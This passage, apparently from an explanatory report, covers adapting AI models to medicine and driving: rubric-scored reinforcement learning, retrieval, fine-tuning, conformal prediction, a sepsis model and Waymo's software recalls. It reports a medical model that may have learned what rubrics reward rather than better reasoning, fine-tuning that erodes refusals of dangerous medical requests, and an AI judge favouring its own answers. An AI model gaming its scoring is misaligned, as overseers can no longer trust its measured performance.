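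Reinforcement learning needs questions and a way of scoring answers, but no example answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. For multiple-choice questions, the score can be whether the answer is right. For open questions, another model can check the answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good reply should cover. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces, so on its own it never taught the model about AHA-Medicine. Chen and colleagues therefore add a stronger model's answer to the group, and drop that answer once the model being trained can match its score.

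The model may learn to score well without giving better answers. Chen and colleagues built HuatuoGPT-3, a medical model, from a general model with 27 billion weights, and the resulting gains were uneven.

| Model | HealthBench Professional (open questions, marked by rubric) | MedXpertQA (difficult multiple-choice questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, the base model | 33.3 | 40.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-3-27B | 71.4 | 48.1 |
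| GPT-6 Astra, a general model | 62.5 | 64.4 |

The adapted model beats a leading general model on HealthBench but is far behind it on MedXpertQA. Its training rewards followed the HealthBench scoring protocol, so some of its 38-point gain on that test probably comes from learning what rubrics reward. Its 7-point gain on MedXpertQA is likely a better guide to how much its medical reasoning improved, although its training also included multiple-choice questions.

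### Changing what the model reads

Retrieval-augmented generation adapts a model to a field without changing its weights. The system searches a collection of approved documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. A hospital can then change the system's advice by replacing a document, and staff can check an answer against the retrieved passages. However, someone has to keep the collection up to date. If a withdrawn guideline stays in it, the system may give outdated advice with a citation that makes it look reliable. The search can also miss the right passage.

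*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) directly compared retrieval with medical training. It tested Gemma 3 4B, a small general model from Google, and MedGemma 4B, its medical version, on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, using the same prompts and settings for both.

| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
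|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training added 6.8 percentage points, while neither effect of retrieval was statistically significant. But the retrieved passages were explanations from a different set of exam questions, so they may not have contained the information needed to answer a given question.

*MedMeta* (2026) reached the opposite practical conclusion on a task better suited to retrieval. Models had to write the conclusion of a meta-analysis from the studies it covers. MedGemma did better than Gemma without the source material, but human experts and AI judges found no significant difference between them when the material was in the prompt. Retrieval seems to replace medical training only when the documents contain the answer and the model can use them.

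Prompting takes the fewest resources of any method. The developer changes the instructions or adds a few worked examples, and needs only enough test cases to compare versions. However, small changes in wording can change the answers, and so can the choice of language. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), two physicians marked models' answers to cases written in English and in French. They gave GPT-4-Turbo full marks on 42% of 64 general-practice cases in English but only 27% in French. The newer o3 varied less on these cases (64% and 58%), and did better in French on 34 cases of infectious disease. A hospital that works in French therefore can't rely on a validation done in English, even if the model and the cases are the same.

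### Damage to safety training

Fine-tuning can undo a chat model's earlier training to refuse dangerous requests. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with 1,100 high-risk medical queries about subjects such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, compared with 61.2% for UltraMedical, a medical model from the same Llama family.

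Such a large loss of safety is avoidable, since another medical fine-tune of the same Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8% of the queries. The Qwen version of Aloe-Beta, a medical model, gave unsafe answers about as often as its general counterpart (22.6% against 20.7%), but the Llama version did so much more often than its counterpart (23.9% against 1.6%). Starting from a safe model therefore does not ensure that the adapted model will be safe.

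Safety can deteriorate even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that models refused fewer dangerous requests after ordinary adapter training on medical exam questions. Its own training method, which protects the internal features involved in refusals, preserved more refusals but gave slightly lower accuracy on the exam task. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests safety over several turns of conversation in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

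The result also depends on the test, since controlling a care robot is a different task from answering questions about poisons. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart, the reverse of what Li and colleagues found, while Aloe and two other medical models were less safe. The right behaviour also depends on the user, since a toxicologist may need to know a dose that a model should withhold from the public. Developers therefore need to repeat safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, using the kinds of request that their own users will make.

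### Whether medical training still pays

A medical model may beat a general one simply because it is newer or larger, so it is more informative to compare the medical model with the base model it was built from. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes several such comparisons using 19 benchmarks with checkable answers. It summarises the results as a win rate, which measures how often a model beats the others.

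| Base model | Medical version | Win rate of base model | Win rate of medical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Medical training helped the two smaller models and made almost no difference to the largest. Baichuan-M3 did beat its base model on open-ended tasks, scoring 0.568 against 0.516, but AI judges scored the answers. Buskila's gain of 6.8 points for MedGemma 4B is consistent with the first row. That gain may be somewhat inflated, because either model could have seen the exam questions during training. Buskila has no reason to think that this favoured MedGemma, but a developer collecting medical text is more likely to include exam material.

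The benefit is harder to find when models read a supplied text. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) asked models to critically appraise full scientific articles and found a significant difference in only one pair of general and medical models. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical was slightly less accurate than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on jargon in health records, by 0.3 to 2.0 percentage points on one of the two tasks, depending on the prompt. These results and that of *MedMeta* suggest that medical training mainly improves what a model can recall, which helps small models most.

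Earlier work was more negative. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven medical language models with their base models on medical questions, giving each model three worked examples first. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%, and the rest were ties. A larger study of ten models, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), found that the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons on questions about clinical notes and lost 56.7%. None of the medical models that also accept images consistently improved on its base model.

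These studies tuned the prompt separately for each model, whereas Warner and Buskila used the same prompts for both models in a pair. A shared prompt may suit one model better, and Jeong and colleagues showed that the choice between shared and separate prompts substantially affects the conclusions. Sharing a prompt tests what happens when a hospital swaps one model for another and changes nothing else, while tuning prompts separately tests which model is better after a developer has put equal work into both. Recent medical models may also be better than those of 2024, and no study here separates this explanation from the difference in prompting.

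A hospital can also use a much larger general model. General models took the top places in both parts of *Medmarks*. On the recent cases in *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model. The smaller models' scores also give little support for specialisation. MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%, while Qwen3-14B, a general model about half its size, scored 15.4%. *LiveMedBench* still describes small medical models as promising, because MedGemma's score was close to the 6.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

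The case for specialised training is therefore strongest where a large general model is unavailable or wasn't trained on the necessary data. Data protection rules may require a hospital to run a small model on its own computers. A general model also hasn't been trained on the hospital's private records or scanner images, and its training data will include few examples of a rare disease. Exam benchmarks can't measure how much training on such material would help, because they don't contain it. For rare diseases, even a local test set may have too few cases to measure the benefit.

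### Clinical products against general assistants

Doctors buy finished products rather than base models, and in June 2026 two studies of these products reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, that compared three general models with two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The general models did better both on 500 benchmark questions marked by AI models and on 100 questions based on real physician queries and marked by 12 physicians. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing that the general models had trained on the benchmark answers and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

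In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. The main test used 620 real questions matched to each physician's specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points.

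The disagreement may be partly due to where the questions came from. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU study took its real questions from a ChatGPT system used within an organisation, while their own came from OpenEvidence. Doctors may ask each tool different questions, so each study may have favoured the kind of system that supplied its questions. When Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench instead, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points.

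There are other reasons to be cautious about the second study. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed it. Every system also had more wins than losses on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which may partly explain its low score.

Replacing the physicians with AI judges would not have solved these problems. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings of the systems were negatively correlated with the physicians' rankings. This is a reason to distrust small differences on any benchmark graded by a single language model.

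Neither study shows whether specialised training caused the difference, because a product also includes a search system, instructions and a layout. An overall win rate also doesn't show which tool suits a particular task. One physician told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. A hospital choosing a tool for dose lookups should test it on dose lookups, including questions where the right response is that the sources give no answer.

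### Pre-trained models in driving

Developers of driving systems face a similar choice between a model with general knowledge and a system built for the task. In a modular system, one part detects objects, another predicts where they will move, and a third plans the car's path. Engineers can test each part and find which one failed, but an error or omission in one part affects those that follow. An end-to-end system trains a single network to turn sensor data into a path, so it can use details that a fixed interface between modules would discard. A vision-language-action model starts from a network pre-trained on images and text and learns to output driving actions as well. Its pre-training may allow it to interpret an unusual road sign, but it is often too large to run quickly on a car's computer.

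In *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act*, Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) transfer knowledge from a large model to a smaller driving network, so the car does not need to run the large model. They use adapters to fine-tune a vision-language model with 8 billion weights on questions about driving scenes. Its descriptions of signs, road layout and likely intentions then help to train the smaller network. At this stage the network learns by imitating recorded human driving, which limits it to behaviour in the recordings.

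During reinforcement learning, the system then tries alternative paths in a world model, a network that predicts how the surrounding scene will change if the car follows a given path. The reward combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress, keeping a safe distance and driving smoothly. The finished system scored 91.4 on the first version of NAVSIM, a driving benchmark. However, its safety training depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the predicted scene omits a cyclist, a path that would hit the cyclist earns the same reward as a safe one.

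A driving network can also score well while failing to anticipate other vehicles. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained driving networks on recorded traffic and in simulation. The best network trained by reinforcement learning covered 99% of the distance to its goals on average. The researchers then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to try to read from a network's internal activity where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later. In near-collisions, this information often appeared too late or not at all.

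Removing random vehicles from the simulation, which should make driving easier, made the networks drive worse. This suggests they used other cars partly as a shortcut, for example to infer where the road goes. When the researchers corrected a network's internal prediction of another vehicle, its planned path often became safer. A modular system outputs its predictions explicitly, so engineers can check them without probes. These were research networks trained without traffic-light scenes, and the results don't show how often a commercial robotaxi makes the same error.

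The Boston driving policy described earlier adapted to simulated Singapore by practising on the city's map, without recordings of local drivers. This suggests that a model may not need such recordings to adapt to a new city's road layout or to driving on the left. It is little evidence that the car's cameras would recognise local vehicles and signs, which a developer has to test with local recordings and supervised driving. Developers also need to address traffic law separately, because most errors in the six-country test of driving questions came from missing knowledge of local rules. Retrieval could supply the text of those rules, but the car would still have to apply them in time.

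### Building on another company's model

Hospitals and product developers seldom train the base model themselves, and few of the companies that train one publish all of its training data. A developer therefore can't tell whether the data included a public test, or how many of the medical texts were outdated or described patients unlike its own. Downloading the weights doesn't help, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the training data from them. Private local cases make a better test if they have never been online.

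Downloaded weights stay the same, but a company that hosts a model can change its weights, hidden instructions or safety filters without announcing it. Feng and colleagues could identify the version of OpenEvidence they tested only by its date, 15 June 2026, because it had no version number. A hospital that bought the product because of their results could not confirm that it was getting the same system. When a base model changes, an adapter BA trained for the old W may also do something different when added to the new one, and a carefully tuned prompt may stop working.

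Third parties can also alter a model before a hospital uses it, which adds uncertainty about how it will perform. Buskila's experiment used a copy of MedGemma that a member of the public had compressed to 4 bits per weight. Warner and colleagues found that 8-bit compression made little difference to one general model, while 4-bit compression caused a small but consistent loss of performance. A hospital should therefore validate the exact file it will run, rather than rely on results for a model of the same name.

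For a hosted model, the hospital can ask for a contract that specifies a fixed version and notice of changes. It can also keep a private set of cases and rerun them on a schedule, because it has no other way to detect an unannounced change. These tests will catch a broad decline but can miss a rare fault. If an update introduces an error that affects one question in 1,000, a set of 300 randomly chosen questions has only about a 26% chance of including one that is affected.

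## Operating limits, and detecting when a system has left them

Scheduled tests can show that a model has changed, but a car must also detect a flooded road, and a ward alarm must detect a patient unlike any in its training data. Developers therefore specify the conditions in which a system may run and add checks for unfamiliar conditions during use. Neither measure helps if the system detects a hazard and then responds wrongly. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled its driving software for five faults between December 2025 and November 2026, and in at least three of them the car had detected the hazard.

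### How developers write down operating limits

California's regulations describe an ODD in terms of area, road type, speed range, weather, time of day and any other constraints. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) to the state's public utilities commission gives the company's ODD for California.

| Condition | Waymo's ODD for California |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, rural roads, car parks and driveways |
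| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, but no driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

This ODD excludes very little. It doesn't mention temporary conditions such as roadworks, floodwater or a police officer directing traffic, so they fall inside it by default. ISO 34503, an international standard for writing ODDs, provides a more detailed format, with separate headings for scenery (including temporary structures), the environment and other traffic.

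Waymo also reserves the right to restrict its cars further at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. The letter spells out the broad limits that the regulator approves, but not these narrower ones, which the company can change from day to day.

An operational design domain (ODD) sets out the conditions in which a company says its system can be used, and these may differ from the conditions in the training data. A company can include all fog in its car's ODD whether its recordings contain ten hours of dense fog or ten thousand. It can also remove fog from the ODD overnight, while collecting the missing recordings may take months. If the ODD includes a condition that the data lack, the car may drive in that condition, and its models will have to extrapolate. Training data from conditions outside the ODD do no harm.

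Gaps in the data are easy to overlook because an ODD lists conditions one at a time, while hazards often combine them. Suppose that 30% of a company's recordings were made at night, 20% on freeways, 3% in heavy rain and 2% at roadworks. If these conditions occur independently, 10,000 hours of recordings would contain only about 22 minutes of freeway roadworks at night in heavy rain, even though the ODD may allow all four together.

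A medical device's intended use is a similar promise, but it is mostly enforced by people. Hospital staff choose which patients to use the device on, and American doctors may generally use an approved device outside its intended use if they judge that it will help. Software can enforce some limits, for example by rejecting a chest X-ray when the file gives the patient's age as six. It can't check a limit such as "patients with suspected pneumonia" if the doctor hasn't recorded the suspicion. In a driverless car, the operator and the software must enforce every limit because there is no driver to do it.

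### Checks on unfamiliar inputs

The simplest run-time check uses the model's confidence. A classifier assigns a probability to each label, and the system withholds its answer if the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 0.9. This works fairly well for ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind, such as a blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist. It is less reliable for unfamiliar inputs, because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the labels the model was trained to recognise. If a horse crosses the road, a model with labels only for cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to divide all of the probability among those three.

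A model's confidence can even increase as inputs become less like its training data. In logistic regression, the log-odds are proportional to the distance from the decision boundary. If one patient has a predicted risk of 88%, a patient twice as far from the boundary has a predicted risk of 98%, and one four times as far has a predicted risk of 99.97%. The model gives these figures even if nobody in the training data had such extreme blood results.

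An out-of-distribution score instead measures how far an input lies from the training data. A common choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the list of features that the network computes for the input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those features in the training data. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training examples hardly vary.

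The developer then sets a cut-off that familiar inputs seldom exceed. In a car, they must exceed it very rarely, because if the system checks ten frames a second and 1% of familiar frames exceed the cut-off, it gives a false warning every ten seconds on average. Raising the cut-off reduces false warnings but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. Nobody can measure exactly how many, because developers can test only the unfamiliar conditions that people have thought of. The score also depends on what the network's features record. If they don't distinguish deep water from a wet surface, a flooded lane will score as familiar.

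A third check is to run an ensemble, a group of separately trained models, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The underspecification experiments described earlier support this, since the retrained copies differed mostly on unfamiliar images. However, running several large networks at once puts a heavy load on a car's computer, and the models may share a fault. If they have all learned to detect collapsed lungs by the chest tube used to treat them, they will all classify an untreated patient as healthy.

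### Conformal prediction

Unlike these checks, conformal prediction provides a guaranteed error rate, by giving a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It works with any model, but the developer needs n labelled calibration examples that were not used in training. The usual procedure is as follows.

1. For each calibration example, compute a score s(x,y) that is high when the label y fits the input x badly. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
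2. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Let q be the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new input x, output the set C(x) of all labels y for which s(x,y) ≤ q.

The guarantee is that

P(the correct label is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration examples and an error rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. When the new example's score is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee is the same for a poor model as for a good one, but a poor model produces larger sets. For a sepsis alarm, a set containing both "sepsis" and "no sepsis" does not show which is correct.

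The argument about ranks requires the examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from the same population meet this condition, but a patient from another hospital may not, because the model may fit such patients worse and give them systematically higher scores. Under this kind of distribution shift, the guarantee can fail, and coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label, can be far below 90%.

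Coverage is also an average. Suppose that nine patients in ten belong to a group with 94% coverage and the tenth belongs to a group with 54%. Overall coverage is

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%,

so the guarantee holds although the model is wrong about nearly half of the smaller group. Like overall accuracy, coverage can also be high when a model misses every case of a rare condition. On the road, errors may come in runs, since consecutive camera frames are so alike. An average error rate of 10% could mean that a car is wrong throughout one journey in ten.

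Developers can reduce the problem by calculating a separate q for each group of patients or for each label. But they have to know the groups in advance and have enough examples of each. For an error rate of 10%, a group needs at least nine calibration examples. With only eight, q would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every label.

### A sepsis model that can decline to predict

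*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that uses conformal prediction to identify cases where it should give no risk score. The model first adjusts each measurement according to how long ago staff took it, then condenses the patient's data into a short list of features. It compares these with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the new patient is too unlike both groups, the model labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a score. Erroneous or missing data can lead to this label, as can a type of patient absent from the training data.

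The researchers trained and tested COMPOSER on 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments in two American health systems. Its AUROC was 0.925–0.953 in intensive care and 0.938–0.945 in emergency departments. Of more than six million prediction windows, it gave no prediction for about 20% of those from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. The higher rate for patients without sepsis is useful because many false alarms might otherwise come from their windows.

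The 8% still matters, as did the septic patients left out of the tests of Epic's second model. If the declined windows count as missed, a sensitivity of 80% falls to about 74%. A hospital comparing COMPOSER with an ordinary alarm should therefore check how each study counts cases without a score, and whether the refusals mainly affect one type of patient, such as people on dialysis, who may have unusual blood results every day.

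The conformal method limits how often the model rejects familiar patients, provided those patients are exchangeable with the stored examples, but it does not limit how often the model accepts unfamiliar ones.

There is some evidence that the whole system helps. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, report that the share of septic patients who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall. It also can't separate the effect of the refusals from that of the alarms.

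### What happens after a refusal

A system that declines to act needs a fallback. It can hand over to a person, stop, or follow a simpler rule, and each option can cause harm in some situations.

Handing over to a person takes time. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, and ten seconds is not long for a passenger to put down a phone and understand the traffic. Waymo's taxis carry no driver, though the company has staff who can assist a car remotely. Handover on a hospital ward is less urgent but can create too much work. If a ward has 30 patients without sepsis and its model assesses each of them hourly, a refusal rate of 20% means 144 refusals a day, too many for staff to reassess the patient each time.

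A hospital will usually need a fallback for when the model gives no score, such as a standard early-warning score based on pulse, breathing and blood pressure. The display should also distinguish "no score" from "low risk", since a tired nurse may read a blank space as reassurance. If the model gave no score because a blood test was missing or out of date, the best response may be to order a new one.

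A driverless car's usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which the risk of a crash is as low as the circumstances allow. Waymo designs its cars to reach one when they encounter conditions outside their operating limits, often by pulling over. But stopping can be dangerous in a freeway lane, on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance, and many cars stopping at once can also cause trouble. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* includes a photograph of a Waymo halted in the road during San Francisco's power cut of 20 December 2025. A power cut can affect every car in a district, so requests for remote help may arrive faster than staff can answer them.

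Developers therefore add rules to stop a car from blocking the road unnecessarily. One such rule contributed to Waymo's first recall in this series.

### Five recalls

American manufacturers report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update or a new restriction, and the cars don't have to return to a garage. The table compares the five faults with Waymo's California ODD. The comparison is only a guide for events in other states, where that ODD doesn't apply.

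| Recall | Inside the written ODD? | Did the car detect the condition? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | The car drove on too soon |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | The car slowed but did not stop |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Yes | Not always | The car missed the zone, or gave priority to avoiding another hazard |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Yes | Unclear | The car entered a closed lane and kept driving |
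| Police hand signals, November 2026 | Yes | Yes, at first | The car did not handle the loss of its view of the officer correctly |

All of these conditions were within the written ODD, and the faults did not come from broken parts. ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction, covers such faults.

**School buses.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars slowed or stopped but sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing. The company explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way,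 and the car moved off to clear the road.

Waymo could therefore trace the fault to one release, even though the feature that caused the movement was older. Tests of the earlier software would not have revealed the fault, because it arose from how the old feature and the new predictions worked together. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, and knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

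Children were sometimes close to the cars, even though there were no collisions. In the incident that led to NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013*, a Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near students who were getting off. An Austin school district letter in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* describes a car that drove on while a student was still in the road.

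The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools when children were arriving and leaving. Waymo declined, saying its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction was complete, as reported in Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This could be true even if the correction made incidents much rarer, because the fault had been widespread for only about two months before the correction, and nearly a year passed between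 the correction and the inquiry. But incidents continued, and NHTSA has yet to determine why.

Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it may seem, because most schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

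On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car responded wrongly to a hazard it had already identified, so no out-of-distribution check was necessary to detect it.

Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report. The interim restriction reduced how often a car would meet deep water, but it depended on someone predicting where the water would be, so a car could still meet water from a burst main on a dry day and have to respond on its own.

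NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 events in which Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones. In six of them, all in Phoenix in April 2026, cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations accounted for closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributes these events to a failure to recognise the zone, to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both.

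Detection was clearly part of this problem, so the remedy included better recognition of construction zones. It also made cars slow down when they detect they *may* be in one. This is a sensible use of uncertainty because, after a false alarm, slowing down does less harm than stopping in a freeway lane. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes after the June remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Published accounts of the recall don't make clear whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and drove on.

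In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass police who were running a "traffic break", in which they weave across the lanes with their lights on to slow all the traffic behind them. Mack Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police when he first encountered one (Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*). A person can work out what the police want without having seen the manoeuvre before, but a model whose training data lacked it may treat the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

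California's motor vehicle department then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Freeways were part of the company's approved ODD when this happened. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a fix.

**Police hand signals.** The other November recall followed a collision. A Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally assume that an order to wait still applied. Checking each camera frame for unfamiliar content would not have helped, because a frame without the officer looks like an ordinary junction. The software has to remember the instruction and decide how long it lasts. Waymo completed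 an update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

Waymo's temporary remedies also varied. For floods and freeways, it restricted where its cars could go while it looked for a fix. For school buses, it kept its service running while it corrected the software, and refused the Austin school district's request to stay away at school times. Avoiding floods loses Waymo much less business than avoiding school buses, because floods are rarer, but school hours are far easier to predict.

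### A good average and a specific unsafe gap

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, at least on city streets. The most detailed published comparison, which covers 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same areas, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, though this figure is less precise because there were very few of them.

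Insurance records support the same conclusion. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

Waymo employees took part in both studies, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because many minor crashes go unreported. These problems are unlikely to account for differences this large. Waymo also withdraws its cars from some of the worst conditions, while human drivers in the comparison may keep driving, but such conditions are probably too rare to explain most of the gap.

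Waymo states that the crash comparison on its safety website covers surface streets, not freeways. It therefore provides no evidence about how safely the cars drive through freeway roadworks, which were the subject of two of the five recalls.

Even on city streets, a fleet can have a low average crash rate and still be dangerous in a particular situation. Suppose that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and an automated fleet has 0.8. Over 100 million miles, that is 400 crashes against 80. If the fleet also meets a situation it handles badly once every 100,000 miles, and injures someone in 1% of these encounters, that adds 10 crashes. The fleet's total is then 90, which is still 78% fewer than human drivers have.

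The school-bus fault was too rare to show up in such an average. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its investigation. At that rate, they drove roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November 2025, with one known citation for every 1.5 million miles. None of the incidents led to a collision, so they added nothing to the crash rate.

A short record without crashes is also weak evidence that a fault is harmless. If cars enter closed freeway lanes 11 times without a collision, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. The potential harm is large because the people in a closed lane are often workers on foot.

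Crash rates also don't show how widely a fault is distributed. A careless driver who passes school buses endangers the children on a few routes, but Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the fault, so any of them might have made the same error in similar circumstances. This makes the fault more urgent to correct, though one successful update can remove it from the whole fleet.

To judge a specific gap, regulators need the number of failures per encounter, such as how many stopped school buses a car illegally passes out of every hundred it meets. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on the recall, but the company's report to NHTSA gives neither that rate nor the rate for Waymo's cars. The Austin district could therefore count violations but could not check Waymo's claim that its cars did better than human drivers.

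## Validation: what each kind of test can show

A test before release, like crash statistics, can cover thousands of cases and still be unable to expose a particular fault. The table lists the main tests for medical systems, roughly from weakest to strongest evidence that patients will benefit. Monitoring comes last because it continues for as long as the system is in use.

| Test | Fault it can expose | Fault it can miss |
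|---|---|---|
| Random split of one dataset | The model has memorised its training examples | A shortcut that works throughout the dataset |
| Later data from the same site | The model depends on conditions that have since changed | Dependence on that site's equipment and habits |
| External validation | A shortcut tied to the original site | A shortcut that works everywhere, such as a chest tube |
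| Silent trial | Inputs arrive late or not at all | Staff ignore or misread the output |
| Trial with real users | People enter poor inputs or misuse the answers | Rare harm, and slow effects on health |
| Randomised trial on outcomes | Accurate output does not make patients healthier | Rare harm, and faults in later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Performance declines, or a rare fault appears | Harm that nobody records or links to the system |

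### Tests on recorded data

A random split tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) recommends cross-validation or bootstrapping for this kind of internal test. In cross-validation, the developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains ten models and tests each on the part left out of its training. Bootstrapping does a similar job with repeated random samples, but neither method can reveal a fault that all the data share.

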